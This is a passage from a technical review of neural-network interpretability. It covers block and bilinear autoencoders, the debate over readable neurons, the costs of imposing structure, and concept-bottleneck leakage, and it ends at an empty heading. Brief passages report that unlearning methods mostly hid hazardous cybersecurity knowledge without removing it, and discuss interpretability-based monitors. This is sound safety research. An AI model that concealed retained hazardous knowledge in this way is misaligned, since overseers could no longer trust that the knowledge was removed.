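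Bhalla and colleagues also tried to put the pieces back together without knowing the concepts in advance. They recorded only whether each feature was active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = 0) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j are active together more often than their individual rates would predict, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that jointly capture a shape have positive values, while tiles such as "Monday" and "Thursday" have negative ones, so a group of features linked by strong values of either sign suggests a single shape. Comparing the features' directions could miss such a group, because Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on the circle. In the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes.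 In a language model, the method recovered shapes that the researchers had already found with templates, and some new ones. The researchers still consider this regrouping unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things, but call it the best option until better tools exist.

### Blocks instead of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built block-sparse featurizers, whose basic unit is a block of several directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the activations within an active block are unrestricted. The length of a block's activation vector indicates whether its concept is present, and the vector's direction indicates the concept's value.

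They tried three designs. One keeps the blocks with the longest activation vectors. Another does the same but requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The Group Lasso design shortens every block's activation vector z_g by a fixed amount θ and removes the block if nothing is left:

z_g ← max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) × z_g

With θ = 1, the vector (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), which still points at 53 degrees. Subtracting 1 from each number would instead give (2, 3), which points at 56 degrees, and would shift the concept to a slightly different value.

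On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the best-matching block reproduced 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 53% for the best match in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Fel and colleagues generated these mixtures using the method's own assumptions, so the test shows that blocks work when concepts lie in separate low-dimensional subspaces.

Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so to choose a block size for real embeddings, Fel and colleagues compared the total amount of information needed to describe the embeddings. On DINOv3, an image model, all three designs gave shorter descriptions than methods based on single directions, and most concepts occupied two to four dimensions. The blocks also revealed surfaces for lighting and shadow that nobody had looked for. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, neurons that researchers had long known as separate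 detectors for curves at different angles all read from one continuous curve manifold. Fel and colleagues describe any such tool as a hypothesis about how the embeddings arise.

### Squared features

Dooms and colleagues changed the feature itself. Their bilinear autoencoders compute each activation from squared projections:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The directions v and weights λ are learned. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane of v₁ and v₂, and both weights are 1, then z = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every day. One activation detects that a weekday is present, and the two projections identify the day. An ordinary feature in the same plane ranges from −1 to 1 around the circle, and adding two ordinary features only gives a projection onto another direction. With weights of 1 and −1, a squared feature responds to the first direction unless the second is also strong.

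Squaring discards the sign, so a single squared projection cannot distinguish two concepts stored at opposite ends of a line. The decoder also has to rebuild the products of all pairs of coordinates, xxᵀ, instead of x itself.

In language models, features that combined several squared projections lowered the reconstruction error. Dooms and colleagues then fitted autoencoders with different geometric assumptions to the same model. The individual features differed between autoencoders, but together they covered the same subspace of the embeddings. That subspace is better evidence about the model than any single feature, because it did not depend on the choice of assumption.

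### The claim that neurons are readable

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to "mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In many recent language models, a neuron reads the embedding h along two directions, g and u, and computes

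a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed output vector. Because SiLU acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neurons' axes would change what the layer computes, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to have meanings.

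In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its own evidence, including examples that Cammarata had helped publish. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Cammarata blamed much of the confusion in InceptionV1 on its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable, but 99% to 100% were in a version retrained with later architectural improvements at the same size and on the same data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. In the small ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The small versions should have been much less readable if lack of room forced networks to mix unrelated concepts. These results support reading networks as they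 are, but they also show that design choices affect readability, even when they are made for other reasons.

For language models, Cammarata's preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B and counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately.

| Meaning of the activations | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
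| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Offshoots can look unrelated unless their growth is traced through training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise.

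### Testing the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. The paper then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others.

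They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether a second model could predict the neuron's behaviour from it. The second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron. In a harder test, the second model estimated the activation at every token in passages where the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the real activations with these estimates undid 73% as much of the damage from deleting the neuron as the best possible replacement could. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

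*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, John the Evangelist. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if one considers only what activates it. In about 1% or less of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

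These results make the neurons interpretable, but editing one can still affect unrelated concepts. Deleting the "John" neuron to suppress the Gospel writer, for example, would also affect the password tool. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, their output vectors have to overlap, because Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons that write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

Several researchers thought Cammarata had promised too much in the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. *Media Monitor* also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The November measurements partly address Potts's objection,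 but Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how many neurons take part, using 23 open models. It counted the neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

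| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading descriptions of what 286,000 neurons contributed to a single token would take 79 hours at one description per second. Steerling-8B uses at most 160 concepts per token, but these explain only its last step. inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The model that Tigges and colleagues used has yet to be checked for this effect.

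Sparse circuits might shorten the list for a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they used neurons to trace circuits that affect the model's behaviour. But the choice of texts matters for all such work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire studies, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability was partly meant to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity well on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

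If the claims about neurons are correct, they weaken the case for naming concepts throughout a network, because people could read most of its units without a concept library or a sparsity limit. They have less effect on the case for reserving a place for a few concepts. Even when neurons are readable, each concept is still spread across many of them, and a designer who wants to remove a concept needs to find every part of it.

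### The completeness argument

Those who impose structure mainly answer that a search after training can show that a concept is present in one place but cannot show that it is absent elsewhere, since the search may have used the wrong kind of unit or the wrong texts. Fraser made this argument about the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, and it applies equally to neurons, blocks and squared features.

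Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit, so a good score doesn't show that it has found most of them. Even when neurons are readable, deleting a fact can be difficult. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons. Most of these were recognisably related to the fact, but anyone trying to delete it would have to find enough of them to block every route the model could use to recall it.

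Searching for structure after training can expose a failed attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model, though it cannot prove that an attempt succeeded. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. The models answered fewer test questions correctly, but neurons helped to reveal that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

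Imposing structure does not prove that a concept is confined to one place either. A network can still keep a second copy of an anchored concept elsewhere, and Cloud and colleagues' certificates show only what one trained decoder could recover. But because training has pushed the concept towards a known place, and sometimes away from the rest of the network, the designer can start searching for remaining traces with a definite prediction of where the concept should be absent.

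Many uses do not need a complete search. To detect harmful text, a monitor needs only one reliable sign of it, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally did this better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards such uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that their Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, from decomposing models completely to monitoring them and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Permanently removing a dangerous ability requires a more thorough search, because a single missed copy may be enough to restore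 it, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

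## The cost in reconstruction and performance

Methods that look for structure after training leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't make it perform worse. Imposing structure during training can reduce performance, by an amount that depends largely on whether the network could have reached the same loss with the structure in place.

### Free constraints and binding constraints

Every rotation of an autoencoder's latent space gives the same reconstruction error, so a constraint that only selects one rotation can leave the error unchanged. A constraint that removes capacity also leaves the error unchanged while the network has capacity to spare, but it must raise the error once the network needs that capacity.

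Suppose an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder compresses colours whose red, green and blue values vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The table gives the lowest mean squared error it can reach.

| Constraint | Four latent numbers | Three latent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First axis reserved for red | 0 | 0 |
| First axis empty | 0 | 0.028 |
| First two axes empty | 0.028 | 0.056 |

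With three latent numbers, keeping one axis empty leaves only two to encode the three color channels. The best guess for the missing channel is its average, 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 1/12 on that channel, or 0.028 averaged over all three. Reserving an axis for red adds no error, because the network has to encode red anyway.

These are the lowest errors the constraints allow, and training may not reach them. Hawley and Tackett's network never learned the matrix that would have arranged its points in a ring. A constraint can also help training find a good solution sooner, as Hong and colleagues' helix did for addition, so a constrained model can perform better in tests than an unconstrained one.

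Restricting the form of the decoder can increase reconstruction error even when the latent space has enough dimensions. For example, the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a curve, and each can be compressed to one number z, its first coordinate. A decoder that outputs (z, z²) reconstructs all three exactly. A linear decoder can only output points on a straight line, and the best line, horizontal at a height of 2/3, gives a mean squared error of 0.11 per coordinate.

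*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) states that a linear decoder can be perfect only if the data lie in a flat subspace, while a linear encoder needs only some linear projection that keeps different data points apart. In the paper's experiments, making the encoder linear worsened reconstruction only slightly. The loss would be greater for a full circle encoded as a single number, because every projection of a circle onto a line maps pairs of different points to the same place.

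### Linear decoders for single cells

Some biologists have accepted the more expensive constraint because a linear decoder shows which genes vary together. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, compressed measurements of gene activity in single cells. A neural network would normally convert a cell's latent coordinates z into the expected activity μ of each gene g. They used a weighted sum instead:

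μ_g = Σ_d w_gd z_d

The weight w_gd gives the change in gene g when coordinate d rises by 1, and it is the same for every cell. In a nonlinear decoder, the change would depend on the cell's other coordinates.

A model with 20 coordinates was fitted to 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. One coordinate followed two genes that are important in the epiblast, an early embryonic tissue, and another followed haemoglobin genes in developing red blood cells. The reconstruction error was higher than with a nonlinear decoder. Requiring the coordinates to be positive and add up to 1 made it easier to group cells by the genes they were using, but raised the error further.

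The size of this penalty depends on how tightly the model compresses its input. In *CIPHER*, a framework for designing experiments that measure gene activity, a linear decoder fell behind mainly when it had only 3 to 6 features. Adding one hidden layer nearly closed the gap, and deeper decoders gave no consistent further benefit.

*siVAE* points out that Svensson and colleagues' model differs from a standard variational autoencoder in both its linear decoder and the distribution it assumes for the measurements. Changing only the distribution made a nonlinear model worse, so a comparison that changes both could overstate how much linearity hurts performance.

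*Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) constrains the encoder by tying each latent factor to the genes of a known biological process. Strict enforcement made the factors interpretable but reconstructed the data much less well. A looser version reconstructed the data better than an unconstrained network, but its encoder was only slightly sparser, so it lost much of the gain in interpretability.

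### Rate and distortion in a β-VAE

A β-VAE limits how much information the latent space carries, which makes the price of its constraint easier to calculate. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, named the two terms of its loss. The distortion D is the reconstruction term with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The rate R is the average KL divergence, before β multiplies it. If I is the information that the embedding carries about the input and H is the entropy of the data, then

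H − D ≤ I ≤ R

so D + R can never fall below H. A β-VAE minimises D + βR, which means that an extra nat of rate is worthwhile only if it reduces the distortion by more than β nats.

The earlier example had two independent factors with variances 1 and 0.3 and a linear decoder. Its rates and errors are as follows.

| β | Rate (nats) | Squared error, both factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.4 |
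| 4 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.3 |

In images, the lost information appears as blur. When the rate is too low to distinguish two images, the decoder must give both the same output. If a pixel is 1 in one image and 0 in the other, the decoder minimizes the average squared error by outputting grey (0.5), which has an error of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always outputting 0 or 1. Raising β makes more images indistinguishable, so more of their edges turn grey.

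A powerful decoder can avoid blur, however. Alemi and colleagues also used one that generates pixels one at a time, each depending on those before it. Trained on handwritten digits, it could produce sharp images using almost no information from the latent space, but the images did not always show the right digit.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Sum | What the reconstruction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
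| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | the digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | the digit and its stroke width |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | nothing (an 8 became a 3) |

The last two models have almost the same total loss, but only one has a useful embedding. Alemi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the rate and the distortion separately.

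They also found a case in which learning a useful embedding did not worsen the model's match to the data. In an artificial data set, the true hidden variable carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. Ordinary training matched the distribution of the data with a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they added a penalty for missing a target rate of 0.5, the model used 0.4999 nats and matched the data just as well. Its latent space had two clusters, one for each true class.

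### A layout for droplet shapes

Reconstruction error is measured at the training examples, so it gives little information about the latent space between them. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, needed that space to be meaningful because they wanted to estimate the shapes an inkjet droplet passes through between two frames of a film, using 301,539 outlines of other droplets.

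Their autoencoder reduces each outline to two or five numbers. A structure term pulls the embeddings of similar outlines together and pushes other pairs apart. Like Fraser and Wielopolski's anchor, this term takes effect only after an initial period of training.

To test the layout, Hashemi and colleagues sorted the outlines into four groups by shape and again by position in the latent space. They scored how well the two groupings agreed, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. With five latent numbers, a plain autoencoder scored 0.063 and the structured one 0.781. The higher score mainly shows that training achieved its aim, because the structure term and the reference groups both come from the same measure of similarity. On a more independent task, predicting a droplet's outline from the printer's settings, the difference between the two models was within the noise.

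The layout raised the models' error in filling in missing film frames from 0.078 to 0.101 radians. For comparison, two random outlines are 1.06 radians apart. The plain autoencoder did better because this test depends mostly on accurate reconstruction.

The structured model's squared reconstruction error was 2.2 times that of a rival autoencoder that penalized uneven stretching by the decoder when both used five latent numbers, and 3.2 times when both used two. Hashemi and colleagues describe the gap with five numbers as 4% of the distance between two random outlines. However, their reported errors, 0.198 radians for the structured model and 0.133 for the rival, imply a gap of about 6%, and the same conversion gives about 11% with two numbers. The rival's layout was no better, with a grouping score of only 0.057 with five numbers.

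### Orthogonal vectors for reasoning

An orthogonality loss can help one task and harm another. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that receives extra vectors from a second network before it answers. They had hoped each vector would contribute something different, but the vectors mostly varied within the same few directions, so they added a penalty on the average squared cosine between the vectors.

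The system was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 = 65. With 16 vectors, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 51.1% to 62.6%. Without the penalty, accuracy rose up to eight vectors and fell at 16, so the 11.5-point gain overstates the advantage over the best unpenalised model. But the penalty let the system use the extra vectors.

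In large-scale training on web text, stronger penalties worsened perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that redundant vectors help pass on confident next-word predictions, whereas solving a puzzle requires the vectors to do different things. The penalty did not systematically improve performance on grade-school maths problems.

### Evenly spread embeddings

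*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) challenged many researchers' expectation that language models would improve if their embeddings varied equally in every direction, a property called isotropy. It also challenged some of the evidence for that expectation. Earlier work had often measured isotropy by the average cosine between embeddings. But this average can be high just because their mean is far from zero, and subtracting the mean lowers it without changing how the embeddings are spread.

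Rudman and Eickhoff used a score computed from the variances along the embeddings' main directions, which is 1 when all are equal and 0 when only one is nonzero. Their loss was

total loss = task loss + λ × (1 − score)

One study fine-tuned three small language models on nine tasks, using a parameter λ that makes the spread of embeddings more even when positive and less even when negative. Making the spread less even improved the average score in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, though never by much more than one point. The study suggests that classifiers need embeddings to form clusters, which an even spread works against. It also cautions that fine-tuning changes a model rapidly, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

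Later work casts doubt on any general rule. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that a more even spread of embeddings has helped with judging sentence similarity but does not necessarily help with clustering, and concludes that the best degree of evenness may depend on the task.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, looked at pretraining. They trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters and measured the effective rank of the final matrix, which converts embeddings into scores for each token. If pₖ is the share of the kth singular value in the total, the effective rank is

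exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix's singular values are distributed, so two equal values give a rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. The best models often had a high effective rank, but some models with almost the same loss had very different ranks. Larger batches raised the rank without reliably improving performance, and weaker weight decay lowered it with inconsistent effects. None of the geometric measures reliably predicted performance on later tasks. However, when Kulkarni and colleagues stored the models' weights at lower precision, the models with the most collapsed matrices lost the most accuracy.

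Their results show that even spread and good performance can be linked because the same training settings affect both. But they varied ordinary settings and did not impose a geometry, so the results don't show what a penalty on spread would do.

### What to hold equal

The table lists the costs of the main methods. The last column shows what was held equal in each comparison, or the result the designers had to reach.

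| Method | Source | Cost or gain | Held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-length embeddings and weights | Loshchilov and colleagues | a tenth of the steps, each up to 80% longer | loss |
| Orthogonality penalty on features | Miller and colleagues | no significant change in maths accuracy | model size |
| Orthogonality loss on reasoning vectors | Coda-Forno and colleagues | 11.5 points higher on Countdown, worse text prediction | number of vectors |
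| Concept whitening | Chen and colleagues | at most 0.6 points of accuracy, with three concepts | network architecture |
| Anchoring with a cleared axis | Fraser and Wielopolski | a fifth latent dimension and extra layers | clean deletion |
| Gradient routing | Cloud and colleagues | significantly lower accuracy in an image classifier | classification task |
| Concept layer | Guide Labs | a penalty that seems to shrink with scale | training compute |
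| Six manifold priors | Hong and colleagues | no average harm to text prediction at 1.07 billion parameters | model size |
| Units on a sheet | Rathi and colleagues | text-prediction loss up from 2.966 to 3.075 | model size |
| β-VAE | Higgins and colleagues | blurred images and lost small factors at high β | image data |
| Sparse weights | Gao and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | ability |
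| Graph of similar droplets | Hashemi and colleagues | frame error up from 0.078 to 0.101 radians | latent size |
| Linear decoder | Svensson and colleagues | higher reconstruction error | cell data |

The result of a comparison can depend on what is held equal. If each step of a unit-length model took 80% longer, needing a tenth as many steps would reduce the total time only 5.6-fold. The choice matters much more for sparse weights. Extra units can make up for the lost accuracy, so a comparison at equal loss would show smaller circuits with no drop in performance, while one at equal compute would show a very large drop.

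The effect on performance also depends on the length of training. On Countdown, Coda-Forno and colleagues' penalised model learned more slowly at first but performed better by the end, so a short run would have made the penalty look harmful. Hong and colleagues' helix instead gave a large early advantage that shrank as training continued.

A method can also look good because it uses extra resources. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether their second network helped, separately from the effect of the orthogonality loss. With GPT-2, a small language model, their best system averaged 48.5% on five benchmarks, while GPT-2 alone averaged 47.5% after the same amount of further training. A single GPT-2 with the same number of extra vectors reached 48.1%, more than half of that gain. A larger single model with about as many parameters as the two networks together predicted text better than either.

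Unequal tuning is easy to overlook, but it can account for small differences between methods. Rudman and Eickhoff tuned the usual training settings for every method, but for their own they could also choose among 24 combinations of penalty settings. If all 24 were equally good and chance gave their measured scores a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would still score about 0.6 points above the average, which is as large as many of the gains they report. Their results across a range of penalty strengths, with the other setting fixed, are less open to this problem, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

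## Whether a labelled part of the space means what its label says

A designer who gives up some performance for an axis labelled "red" wants that axis to carry information only about red, and wants no other part of the network to carry that information. Training on concept labels does not guarantee either property.

### A hidden fact in the second decimal

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts named concepts, such as tumour grade, from a biopsy and then uses them to recommend a cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts.

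Suppose the model scores "high-grade tumour" at 0.70 for most high-grade biopsies, but at 0.73 when it detects faint signs of spread. Both scores count as "yes", so concept accuracy stays the same, and the concept loss differs by only 0.04. The next stage can then compute

100 × score − 71.5

which is −1.5 without signs of spread and 1.5 with them. Converted to probabilities, these values recommend aggressive treatment with 18% and 82% confidence. A doctor who reads "high grade: 0.73" has no way of knowing that the last digit decided the treatment.

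Correcting the score makes the problem worse. If the doctor is sure of the grade and sets the score to 1, the formula gives 28.5, and the model recommends aggressive treatment with near certainty, whether or not the cancer has spread.

### The demonstrations of 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested bottlenecks that contained a single concept, on the task of grading arthritis in knee x-rays. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the grade together had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their concept scores must have contained information beyond the concept. Models that learned the two separately, using true labels, had errors close to those from the concept's true value.

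But separate training does not always prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits on "is 4" and "is 5", using a data set with no fours or fives in it. The correct answer to both questions was always no, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, even though the first network had not been trained on that task. The first network's scores depended on how far each image lay from its boundary for a 4 or a 5, and that distance differs between, for example, a 9 and a 0.

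The two results are compatible because the second-stage classifiers were trained on different inputs. Margeloiu and colleagues trained theirs separately, using only true concept values, so it never learned to use the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues trained theirs on the predicted scores.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether adding an unlabelled dimension would keep extra information out of the labelled scores. Their artificial task depended on three independent concepts, of which they labelled only two. The true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875 on the task (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but a jointly trained model with only two scores reached 0.999. Each score predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. When they added the unlabelled third dimension, it did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the two labelled scores still predicted that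 concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

Concept whitening also failed to confine each concept to its own dimension. The whitened dimensions were uncorrelated, but a classifier could still recover each of three digit concepts from any of them. One reason is that each whitened dimension of an image is a map of values, which the usual purity checks reduce to a single number.

### Measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues define leakage as the information a predicted concept carries beyond what the true concept carries. If ĉ is the predicted score, c the true value and y the answer to the task, their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for one concept is

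CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where I is the information that two quantities share and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose half of all patients need aggressive treatment, whatever their tumour's grade. The true grade then has no information about the treatment. If the score is 0.73 or 0.70 for high-grade tumours and 0.23 or 0.20 for low-grade ones, with the higher value marking patients who need the treatment, the score determines the answer completely. CTL is 1, its maximum, although every grade is correct. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

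These scores can detect differences that accuracy misses. On one set of artificial images, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a classifier trained on true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. Across eight data sets, CTL correlated with this kind of loss at 0.49 to 0.84, in every case more strongly than an older leakage score did.

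Leakage increased when the model had little training on concepts, lacked important concepts, had a final classifier too simple for the task, or allowed scores to take more values than the concept needed. Parisini and colleagues therefore advise designers to first predict the task from true concept values. If no classifier does this well, the concept list is incomplete, and a model that still performs well is probably using information outside the listed concepts.

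CTL and ICL assess concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss a code spread over several scores. For example, suppose two scores each have a last digit that is high or low at random, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one is high. Neither digit alone helps to predict the answer or the other digit, so both measures are zero, even though the two digits together determine the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure that could detect such codes. The measure ranks the concepts from least to most relevant and checks whether the learned values predict the answer better than the true ones. In the paper's example of leakage, a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it to predict "male".

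All these measures are estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information measure, mainly on artificial data, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

### Removing the extra information

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final classifier receives it, which makes 0.70 and 0.73 identical. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found almost no leakage in models that do this. But on PartImageNet, which describes 158 classes of object with only 40 concepts, these models classified only 9% to 10% of images correctly, compared with 71% to 75% for models with continuous scores and 77% for an ordinary network. Even a classifier that received the true yes-or-no concepts reached only about 12%, so most of the continuous models' accuracy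 came from information that the concept names don't cover, although these models predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps continuous scores but adds a loss term that pulls each score toward a value fixed by its concept, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. It also adds random noise to the scores, which masks small differences. The paper tests the method by leaving some relevant factors out of the concept list and measuring how much the scores reduce uncertainty about those factors, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of this method.

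| Images | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: strict | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (single objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

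The method removed all leakage from the two artificial sets but almost none from CIFAR-10. On Shapes3D, accuracy was still 100% when a weaker penalty left 2.5% leakage, but it fell to 32.2% when leakage was 0.2%. A small amount of leakage can therefore account for most of a model's performance, so a low leakage score is hard to interpret without the corresponding accuracy.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy is not a defect, because it came from information outside the concepts. Their models predicted concepts about as accurately as ordinary models did. But the method may be sensitive to its settings, since Alshami and colleagues measured its concept accuracy on the bird images at only 72%, compared with the figure of about 96% that Almudévar and colleagues had reported.

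### The argument for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information that the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the component that a user edits.

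Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the model's error after the true concepts have replaced its predicted ones. One bird-identification model trained with this term had 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled activations. It classified 73.3% of images correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model with no leakage, and the two predicted concepts about equally well. Correcting the concepts also improved the leaky model's accuracy more. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the leak-free model. The average was 4.5 between two leak-free models trained from different seeds, and only 2.0 when the leaky model was trained without the extra loss term.

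This is good evidence that a model can use its named concepts sensibly even when it has other information. It is weaker evidence that a score measures the concept it is labelled with, because a model can learn to use corrected values without producing accurate ones itself. Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments trained an ordinary network with no loss for predicting concepts, but sometimes replaced the activations of chosen neurons with the true concept values during training. The network learned to respond well to corrections, but those neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the bottleneck without leakage.

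Parisini and colleagues similarly conclude that an ordinary bottleneck must have leakage if correcting its concepts makes it less accurate, and that it may still have leakage even if corrections help.

### Where the information goes instead

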